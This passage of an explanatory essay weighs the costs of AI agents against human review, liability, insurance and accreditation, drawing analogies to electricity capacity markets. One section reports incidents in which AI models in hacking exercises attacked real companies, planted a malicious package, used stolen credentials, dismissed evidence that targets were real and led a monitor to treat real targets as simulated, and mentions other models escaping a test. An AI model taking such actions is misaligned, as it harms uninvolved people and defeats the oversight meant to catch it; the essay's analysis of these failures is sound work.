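| Agent costs $4 | $17.00 | $24.00 |
| Staff must cover 40% | n/a | $15.00 |
| Staff must cover 100% | n/a | $27.00 |

The standby requirement changes the total most, from $15 to $27, and also determines whether the agent's quality matters. A requirement below 52% of normal volume adds no cost, because the reviewers are enough to meet it. Above 52%, a better agent or a faster review only gives the staff more spare time. At 100%, the firm keeps its whole workforce and also pays for the agent.

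Without a standby requirement, the success rate and the review cost matter about equally, and the agent's price matters least. Making the agent free would save $2 of the $15. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between automation and review costs to widen as computing power makes automation cheaper, while expert checkers become scarcer and wait longer to learn whether a result was right.

The totals in the right-hand column look somewhat more stable than they would be in a busy week. With an agent that is right half the time, reviewing and redoing take up $19.25 of the $20 in wages, so staff would be busy 96% of the time and cases would wait in long queues. The $15 total is also a little low, because it leaves staff no idle time. If staff are to be busy only 80% of the time, they cost $16.25 instead of $13, and the total is $18.25.

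The table also assumes that no errors escape. If some do, the losses they cause can exceed all the other costs. With light review and no standby requirement, the total is $17.78 if an escaped error costs $100 and $107.78 if it costs $1,000.

Herbold's simulations support this. Across 432 scenarios, the cost per feature was 72.6 times as high for safety-critical products, such as medical devices, as for simple web applications. This gap partly reflects Herbold's assumption that a major bug costs $7 million in a safety-critical product and $25,000 in a simple web application. The comparison of agents is more informative. Teams using the weakest agents had 7.6 times the total cost of teams using the best, although the best agents charged over three times as much for the same work. When Herbold kept the weak agents' error rates and raised their price 33-fold, total cost rose by only about 25%,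 in part because the cheapest teams could give more of the work to people.

### The last points of accuracy

So far the agent's success rate has been a given. A firm can often pay to raise it, with a better model or with more examples of its own work, and then has to decide when to stop. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a study from March, argue that the cheapest stopping point often leaves some of the work to people permanently. Their cost equation amounts to:

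total cost = labour cost × (1 − δ × r) + cost of the AI system

Here δ is the share of the work that AI could do, and r is the part of that share that the chosen system takes over. A more accurate system raises r but costs more.

The estimate of r is the share of the worker's uncertainty that the AI removes. Suppose a worker sorts photographs into 16 equally likely species. Finding the right one takes four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. If an AI system narrows the list to two, only one of the four questions remains, so r is 75%. An assumption of the model is that working time falls in the same proportion.

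The cost estimates come from experiments that trained an image model at different sizes and with different amounts of data. For a simple two-way choice, a small, cheap system would save 80.4% of the labour, according to the fitted curve. Using four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times as large would raise the saving to only 91.1%.

A small example (with invented prices) shows why a firm might stop early. It pays people $100,000 a year to sort product photographs.

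| Labour saved | Remaining wages | AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $27,000 | $37,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The step from 80% to 90% costs $7,000 and saves $10,000. The last step saves another $10,000 but costs $33,000, so the firm keeps some of its sorters.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, with accuracy targets based on workers' reports of how often people make mistakes. They considered the wages paid for work that computer vision could do. If every firm builds its own systems, 8.4% of those wages pay for work that is cheapest to automate partially, 2.4% for work that is cheapest to automate fully, and the remaining 89.2% for work that is not worth automating.

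These shares rise sharply when firms share systems. If one system serves the whole economy, full automation becomes the cheapest choice for 95.8% of the same pay, because the development cost is spread over many users. Brookings reports that the share of vision-task pay worth automating similarly rises from 23% to as much as 88% if suppliers serve whole industries at competitive prices.

AI agents are closer to the shared case, since thousands of firms rent the same few models. The claim that partial automation will last is therefore weaker for agents than the paper's summary suggests. It probably holds best for work that is specific to one firm or has very many possible answers. In the model, even when whole industries share systems, zoologists, who may have to tell 250 species apart, hand over about 6% of their working time, all of it to partial automation. Airport security screeners hand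 over 24%, nearly all of it to full automation.

Paying for the last points of accuracy may also let a firm stop checking the agent's work, which the model leaves out. In the $25 case with no standby requirement, raising the success rate from 75% to 91% lowers the cost with full review from $15 to $11. If an escaped error costs $100, the cost without review at 91% is also $11 ($2 + 0.09 × $100). Above 91%, skipping review is cheaper, and each further point saves the firm $1 instead of the 25 cents it would save with full review. A firm that compared only the labour saved at each step would stop improving the agent too early.

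A standby requirement has the opposite effect. If people must be able to cover 80% of the volume, the firm keeps paying them however accurate the agent becomes. This is a second reason to keep people, separate from the cost of accuracy.

### People make mistakes too

These comparisons all assume the $25 person is perfect, which biases them against the agent. Engineers have raised the same objection in defense of wind farms. *Integration Costs* (Milligan, Hodge and colleagues, 2012) describes five utilities that share the reserve needed in case the largest plant on their grid fails. If that plant produces 350 megawatts, each utility keeps 70 in reserve. When one of them builds a 500-megawatt plant, all five must keep 100, and nobody bills the new plant for the difference. *Integration Costs* concludes that any charge for such costs should depend on a plant's performance, not its type.

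For an agent, this means giving the human team its own error rate and supervision cost. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which decides millions of disability claims a year, offers a rough guide to the error rate. American Legion (2026) put its accuracy at over 94% in June. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* gives 93.95% over twelve months, counting each issue in a claim separately. If each claim had five issues, and each issue had an independent 6% chance of error, 27% of claims would contain at least one mistake. The VA's staff had AI-assisted tools, so these figures don't measure human work alone.

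Supervision costs money and is sometimes inadequate. *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), testimony from the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes gaps in how the Department of Veterans Affairs managed training for claims processors and oversaw the quality of contractors' medical exams.

Suppose people get 6% of cases wrong, supervising them costs another 8% of their wages, and each escaped error costs $100. Reviewers still check all of the agent's results, and staff must still cover 80% of the volume. People who redo cases also get 6% of them wrong. The last three columns differ in how many of the agent's wrong results the reviewers miss.

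| Cost per case | People only | Agent, reviewers miss none | Agent, reviewers miss 20% | Agent, reviewers miss 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent charges | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Staff | $25.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Supervision of staff | $2.00 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Error losses | $6.00 | $1.50 | $6.20 | $12.31 |
| Total | $33.00 | $25.10 | $29.80 | $35.91 |

With perfect reviewers, the saving grows from $3 to $7.90, so the original comparison was unfair to the agent. If reviewers miss 20% of the wrong results, the finished work is about as accurate as the human team's, and the saving is $3.20. The saving disappears at a miss rate of about 34%, and at 46%, the rate in the third reviewer study described earlier, the agent costs more than people. Treating both sides alike helps the agent only if reviewers are reasonably good, and GAO warns that AI's lack of transparency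 could make its errors in claims work harder to detect.

People also need backup, since they fall ill and take holidays. But if a fifth of the human team were absent on the same day, the rest would still cover 80% of the work, so this standard adds little to the human cost. A firm with a stricter standard would have to pay for spare people in every column.

Fairer accounting also slightly raises the speedup that Patwardhan and colleagues found for GPT-5. If every piece of work done by hand got the same 109-minute review as the agent's drafts, the speedup from one try would go from 1.12 to 1.20.

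Herbold's human-only teams also make mistakes and spend part of their time looking for them. Teams with agents cost less than these teams in 71.6% of scenarios. The share was 98.8% with the best agents and 55.6% with the weakest. These results come from simulations and depend on optimistic inputs, such as the assumption that an agent adds bugs to real software only as often as it fails a benchmark.

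### Speed, and work nobody would have paid for

A cost comparison measures the cost of getting the same work done, so it excludes the benefit of getting that work sooner or of getting work the firm would otherwise have gone without. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on office agents, distinguishes between the cost of running an agent, the value of what it produces, and the return that remains after human oversight. A firm may still have a good return even if its system cost is high.

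Speed is the easiest benefit to see. On tasks that both completed, the agents in Wang and colleagues' study took 88.3% less time than people, but review and redone work offset much of that saving. If the $25 case takes a person 30 minutes, an agent working at that speed needs three and a half minutes. Adding eight minutes of review, and a full redo by a person for a quarter of the cases, brings the average to 19 minutes, a reduction of just over a third. Agents can also work round the clock, but a draft finished at 2 a.m. waits until a reviewer arrives in the morning.

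Faster work can still be worth a lot to the people waiting for it. The American Legion reports that the VA took an average of 78.6 days to decide a disability claim in May 2026, down from 141.5 in January 2025. It does not say how much of the drop is due to AI. Whatever the cause, the cost per claim does not include the benefit to a veteran of getting paid two months sooner.

Agents can also produce more than people could at any realistic price. In one group of scenarios, Herbold required 1,000 new software features a week, a deliberately extreme number. The best human-only team of up to ten people managed 310, while mixed teams within the same limit could deliver all 1,000.

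The formula changes for work that nobody did before. Suppose an insurer wants to send every customer a letter explaining how it calculated their payment. A good letter is worth $15 to the insurer, so it has never paid a person $25 to write one. If the agent writes the letters and a person reviews them, each attempt costs $8.75. The insurer can throw away the bad letters instead of redoing them, because a customer who gets no letter is no worse off than before. If three-quarters of the letters are usable, each good one costs $8.75 ÷ 0.75 = $11.67, and the insurer gains $3.33 on each.

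An outage doesn't matter much either, so the letters need no standby staff. For work where a mistake does no harm, such as suggesting titles for an internal newsletter, the firm can also skip the review, and a good result costs $2.67. An agent that saves only 12% on the insurer's required work could therefore be a bargain for optional work. If customers come to rely on the letters, though, the insurer will have to pay for standby staff who can write them when the agent is down.

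## Why firms spend too little on oversight, and what could change that

The system cost of an agent includes all the losses from its errors, but the firm that decides how much to check usually bears only some of them. If an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a claim, the customer may live with a ruined kitchen for months, while the insurer eventually pays what it owed anyway. The part of a loss that falls on people outside the firm is an external cost. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore check less than it should.

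### The firm's cost and the total cost

Suppose that in the $25 case without a standby requirement, each escaped error costs $200, of which the firm bears $50 (both figures are invented).

| Policy | Cost before error losses | Cases with an escaped error | Firm's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $25.00 | 0% | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Agent, review everything | $15.00 | 0% | $15.00 | $15.00 |
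| Agent, review the flagged 30% | $7.78 | 10% | $12.78 | $27.78 |
| Agent, no review | $2.00 | 25% | $14.50 | $52.00 |

Partial review is the cheapest policy for the firm. Compared with full review, it saves the firm $2.22 per case but costs other people $15. The total cost is higher than if people did all the work, although the firm's own cost has fallen by almost half.

The firm reviews a result only when the review is worth more than the $6.75 it costs. When a reviewer finds a wrong result, the firm avoids a $50 loss but spends $25 redoing the case, so it gains $25. Half of the flagged results are wrong, so reviewing one is worth $12.50, and the firm does it. Only one in seven of the unflagged results is wrong, so reviewing one is worth $3.57, and the firm skips it. If the firm bore the full $200 loss, reviewing an unflagged result would be worth $25.

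The firm would review nothing if it bore less than $38.50 per error, and everything only if it bore more than $72.25. Bearing about 36% of the loss is therefore enough here for the firm to choose the policy with the lowest total cost.

A firm with regular customers who notice mistakes may already bear that much, because some of those customers will leave. Requiring firms to keep enough staff on standby to cover 80% of the volume also helps, because every review policy then costs $22 before error losses, and even a small liability makes full review the cheapest. The incentive to check is weakest when the victims don't notice the error or never chose to deal with the firm.

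### Claude models in other companies' systems

Both conditions held in a series of incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reports that its Claude models were working on hacking exercises with invented targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had left a connection open.

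Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model also used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

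None of these companies had agreed to take part. The two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. A victim who doesn't notice harm can't complain or sue, so Anthropic might have paid nothing if it had not looked for the harm and reported it.

The incidents are also a documented case of thin review. The earliest of the three dated from April, but Anthropic began its search only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found all three incidents within two days. It acknowledged that it and its partner could have read the records more thoroughly and watched the tests as they ran. The search was quick, but by then Anthropic knew what to look for, which is easier than spotting a problem nobody has thought of.

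In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. It also withdrew its initial view that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. The conditions were unusual because the models had orders to attack something and ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and has not published an estimate of the victims' losses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter Anthropic has since added, which blocks suspicious actions before they run and alerts a person.

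### A model of unchecked deployment

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will leave more and more work unchecked as agents get cheaper, even if every firm acts sensibly in its own interest. In the simplest version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i ÷ K

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

Here i is the task's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI can draw on. w is the wage, t is the time until a mistake would become apparent, and S is the checker's experience.

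A firm uses an agent if the cost to automate is below the wage. It checks the agent's result only if the cost to verify is below B, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. In the $25 case, a check costs $6.75 and B is $3.57 for a result the agent has not flagged, so the firm releases the result unchecked.

More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. Suppose the wage is 1 and half the tasks at each level of difficulty are cheap enough to check. If computing power (K) doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of tasks that firms automate rises from 40% to 80%, and the share they leave unchecked rises from 20% to 40%, even though no firm has become more careless.

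The resulting harm is:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ measures how closely agents follow what people intended, with 1 meaning perfectly. If agents do a million tasks, half of them unchecked, and τ is 0.9, 50,000 tasks' worth of output looks fine but fails its purpose. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. One of their examples is software that passes every test but has a weakness that no one discovers until much later.

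### Does checking stay expensive?

The prediction that unchecked work will keep growing assumes that computing power does not make checking cheaper. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of the model, describes the time a person needs for checking as fixed by biology. In the model itself, however, better monitoring can shorten t, and practice can raise S. But experience also raises wages, and an expert who checks twice as fast for three times the pay costs 50% more per check.

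The use of t is questionable. An examiner spends 12 minutes checking a flood claim and doesn't wait a year to see whether the customer sues. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait because somebody remains liable for the result during that time. But that liability is a cost of the risk that remains after checking, and including it may make mistakes that take longer to surface look harder to catch than they are.

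A search by Anthropic suggests that AI can make some kinds of checking very cheap. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which a Claude model then reviewed. Even at one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review the flagged records alone.

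The same episode also supports a concern from the model, in which firms that rely on AI to check AI appear to verify more while the work gets worse. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of records that included the fourth incident. In later tests, a monitor designed to catch sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

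The assumption that checking is costly therefore seems too pessimistic for faults that leave a clear trace, such as a connection to an outside address. The assumption is more plausible for matters of judgment, such as whether a claim deserves payment.

### Rare losses and hurried workers

A firm can also check too little because it underestimates its own losses. Suppose one case in 10,000 goes wrong and costs the firm $1 million, an average of $100 per case. An office that handles 1,000 cases a year has a 90% chance of no such loss in a given year. In a year without one, its manager sees only that reviewing every case cost $6,750 and caught no million-dollar error.

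The problem gets worse as agents improve, because vigilance becomes more expensive to reward. When a fifth of results are wrong, a $5 bonus for each error caught is worth $1 per review on average. When 1% are wrong, the bonus must be $100 to have the same value. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite research by Bastani and Cachon that reaches a similar conclusion. In Qi and Wang's own model, workers who overrate an AI system cut their effort too far, so a more capable system can lower the combined performance of worker and AI.

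Often an employee decides how carefully to check an AI system's work, and the employee's interests differ from the firm's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on an AI system's answer, or check the answer first. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The table also assumes that doing the task by hand takes the worker 4 units of effort and that the worker is moderately good at checking.

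| What the worker does | AI errors caught | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | n/a | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Uses AI without checking | 0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI and checks | 34% | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Uses AI and checks in a hurry | 6% | 3.1 | 5.3 |

With enough time, the worker checks the AI's answers, and both the worker and the employer gain from the AI. The last row assumes that time pressure doubles the effort of checking. The worker then catches 6% of the AI's errors instead of 34%, and the employer would be better off without the AI. The worker acts reasonably in both cases, and the employer may still believe that somebody checks every answer.

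Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour can change suddenly. A worker who is poor at spotting errors does everything by hand when that takes less than 1.4 units of effort, and passes on every AI answer unchecked when it takes more. At that point, the value to the employer drops from 7.1 to 4.9.

A better agent can cause a similar jump. In the $25 case, suppose the firm can only review everything or nothing, and still bears $50 per error. If the agent is right 70% of the time, the firm reviews everything and the total cost is $16.25, but if the agent is right 75% of the time, the firm reviews nothing and the total cost is $52.

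These results are theoretical and use illustrative numbers, but they show why a firm can't assume that its employees will check more carefully when the stakes for the firm are high.

### Promising power that a plant cannot deliver

Power markets have a longer record of what happens when failure costs a supplier too little. Grid operators in much of the eastern United States run capacity markets, in which they pay plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a shortage and fine those whose plants are not. In *Accreditation, Performance, and Credit Risk in Electricity Capacity Markets*, Mays and Macey (2023) explain why an owner may gain by promising too much.

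In their example, demand is a steady 100 megawatts (MW), and two kinds of plant can supply it. One never fails and costs $87,600 per MW a year. The other costs $45,000 but is out of action 10% of the time. The unreliable plants are split into ten equal groups, which fail independently of each other, but all the plants in a group fail together. Keeping shortages down to 2.4 hours a year takes either 100 MW of reliable plants, for $8.76 million a year, or 200 MW of unreliable ones, for $9 million, so the reliable plants cost less overall.

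With an accurate capacity credit of 44%, the unreliable plants would earn about $38,800 per MW a year, too little to cover their cost, and nobody would build them. An owner who claimed 100% would collect $87,600. Strong enough penalties would take back about $48,800 a year on average and remove the gain from overclaiming. But PJM capped a plant's penalties for a year, and in this example the cap would be $131,400. If the shortages come as one 24-hour event every ten years, the penalty averages only $13,140 a year, and the owner keeps $74,460.

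Overstated credits then drive the reliable plants out of the market. If the grid operator credits the unreliable plants at 60%, it buys 167 MW of them instead of 200, and shortages rise from 2.4 hours a year to about 14.

Real penalties have been weak in much the same way. In a cold spell in January 2014, 22% of PJM's capacity failed, and the penalties came to only $38.9 million, or 0.6% of what plants earned from capacity payments. PJM then raised its penalties, but an owner can't pay more than it has, so beyond a certain point a higher penalty has no effect. After about 57,000 MW was unavailable during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, one owner filed for bankruptcy, and others warned that the penalties might ruin them too.

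Sellers of AI agents could face the same temptation. Suppose buyers will pay $2 per case for an agent that is right 75% of the time and $6 for one that is right 95% of the time. A seller who passes off the first as the second earns an extra $4 per case and causes 20 more failures per 100 cases than promised. If the contract refunds the $6 for each extra failure, the seller gives back an average of only $1.20 per case. The penalty would have to exceed $20 per extra failure, more than three times the price, to make the lie unprofitable.

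This assumes the buyer can count the failures. A buyer who doesn't check the agent's work may never learn that the promise was false.

### Liability

The most direct remedy is to make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. In Catalini and colleagues' model, stricter liability raises B, the amount a firm will spend on checking. In the $25 case, raising the firm's share of each loss from $50 to $73 makes full review the firm's cheapest policy and cuts the total cost from $27.78 to $15.

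The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability in this direction. The directive counts software as a product, according to the European Parliament. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if the firm was not at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially (Product Law Perspective, 2026), which could matter a lot for software that changes every few months. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December, but in June Faegre Drinker (2026) found that many were making no progress.

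The directive does not cover most errors in office work. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that it does not compensate for purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Someone injured by a faulty agent can seek compensation under it, but a customer whose claim is underpaid by $1,000 has to rely on other law. Contracts may not cover such losses either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

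The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such rules, partly because recent incidents happened in tests before commercial release. A law about products on the market may fit such cases poorly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament is split over AI liability rules.

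Liability also works only if victims notice the harm and can prove who caused it. If the firm in the $25 case owes the full $200 but only one victim in four makes a claim, it pays an average of $50 per error and goes back to partial review. Courts could award larger damages to make up for the missing claims, but they could easily set them too high. If reviewers miss a fifth of the agent's wrong results, full review costs $13.75 plus $10 in error losses. The total of $23.75 is still less than the cost of using people, but the firm would give up the agent if it had to pay more than $225 per error.

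Bankruptcy limits liability just as it limits penalties for power plants. Suppose a small firm's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If the firm has only $2 million to lose, its own expected loss is $20,000 a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

### Insurance

Liability insurance can pay victims when the firm cannot. It can also reward oversight if the premium depends on how well the firm checks. In the $25 case with liability for the full $200, a fair premium would be $50 per case with no review, $20 with partial review and nothing with full review, so the firm would choose full review. But if the insurer doesn't measure oversight and charges every firm the same, a firm saves the most by checking nothing, so insurance can make the problem worse. Insurance also cannot fill a gap in the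 law, because an insurer charges only for losses that the firm would have to pay.

Until recently, many firms had cover for AI errors because their policies did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which covers a firm's liability for injury and damage to others. The exclusions apply to any trained system that can create text, images or code. Insurers worry that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could pass a whole batch of faulty goods. Insurers have little loss history from which to price such common-mode failures.

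*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. But insurers are divided and have no clear standard, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

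An insurance exclusion can strengthen oversight. A firm that can't pass its losses on to an insurer has more reason to check its agents' work, as long as it has enough money to cover those losses. If it can't cover them, the victims go unpaid.

Some new insurers want to combine cover with oversight. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million and plans to monitor a client's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would have a direct reason to check well, since it would pay for what it misses. It would also have a reason to dispute claims, and it could go bankrupt if the same fault hit many clients at once.

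### Accreditation and penalties

An independent tester could rate an agent together with the people who check it, much as grid operators rate power plants. The tester could use READY's cautious estimate of reliability as the test. Buyers and insurers would then have a reliability rating that doesn't come from the seller.

Mays and Macey give several reasons to expect such ratings to be too high. Suppliers push for generous ratings, and buyers may not want to pay for protection against events they can't remember. Serious shortages are so rare that a grid operator has to include data from many milder hours, when plants perform better. Suppliers can also change their behaviour after the rating. A plant owner might store less fuel, and an insurer that passed the test with ten careful reviewers might later keep only three.

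Rare errors are hard to test for. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 cases, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a serious mistake, and a new version of the model may arrive before the test is over. Anthropic tests its models extensively, but it said that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the hacking exercises.

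Accreditation can still improve. PJM's latest credit for combined-cycle gas plants is close to Dison's winter estimate and far below what the availability shortcut gives.

Penalties for failing to deliver could supplement the ratings, because penalties depend on what a supplier does after the test. A buyer could require the supplier to deposit money in advance, so that the penalty can be collected even if the supplier goes bankrupt. Mays and Macey warn that this might leave only a few large companies able to compete. Suppliers who face heavier penalties will also charge more for the risk, and someone has to decide whether each failure was due to bad luck or bad management.

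An agent's supplier and its customers can usually agree on what happened in an outage, but penalties for escaped errors would require audits. Suppose an auditor checks a random 2% of the results that a firm used without review. In the $25 case, each escaped error costs other people $150, so the penalty for each error found would have to be $7,500 to have the same effect as charging $150 for every escaped error. A firm might reasonably object to paying that much for one bad claim, even though the average charge would be fair.

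PJM's independent market monitor proposed in 2023 to drop penalties and rely only on accreditation. Mays and Macey doubt that either can work alone. The same is probably true for agents. A rating limits how much a supplier can promise, and applying that limit doesn't require proving fault after every failure. A penalty gives the supplier a reason to keep the promise between tests.

### Required review

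A regulator could also require firms to have people check their agents' work. In the $25 case, requiring full review would give the lowest total cost, and the regulator wouldn't have to measure losses or find victims.

The rule would do harm if it applied to all work. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the total cost per case, including losses from errors, is $4 without review and $9 with full review. Review is worth its cost to society only when the agent is right less than about 96% of the time, and that threshold depends on how much an error and a check cost. A regulator would have to set different rules for different work and revise them as agents improve.

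A bigger problem is that a regulator can easily see whether a firm has reviewers, but not whether they pay attention. If the reviewers in the $25 case approve everything, the total cost is $58.75, compared with $52 for no review. If they miss 46% of the wrong results, as in the earlier study of human reviewers, the total cost is about $35. The agent with full review is better than people alone only if the reviewers miss less than 23% of the wrong results.

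A rule about results would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. It could require reviewers to catch, say, 80% of wrong results, and inspectors could test this by planting errors. The planted errors would have to look like real ones, or reviewers would learn to recognise them and be careful only when they were being tested.
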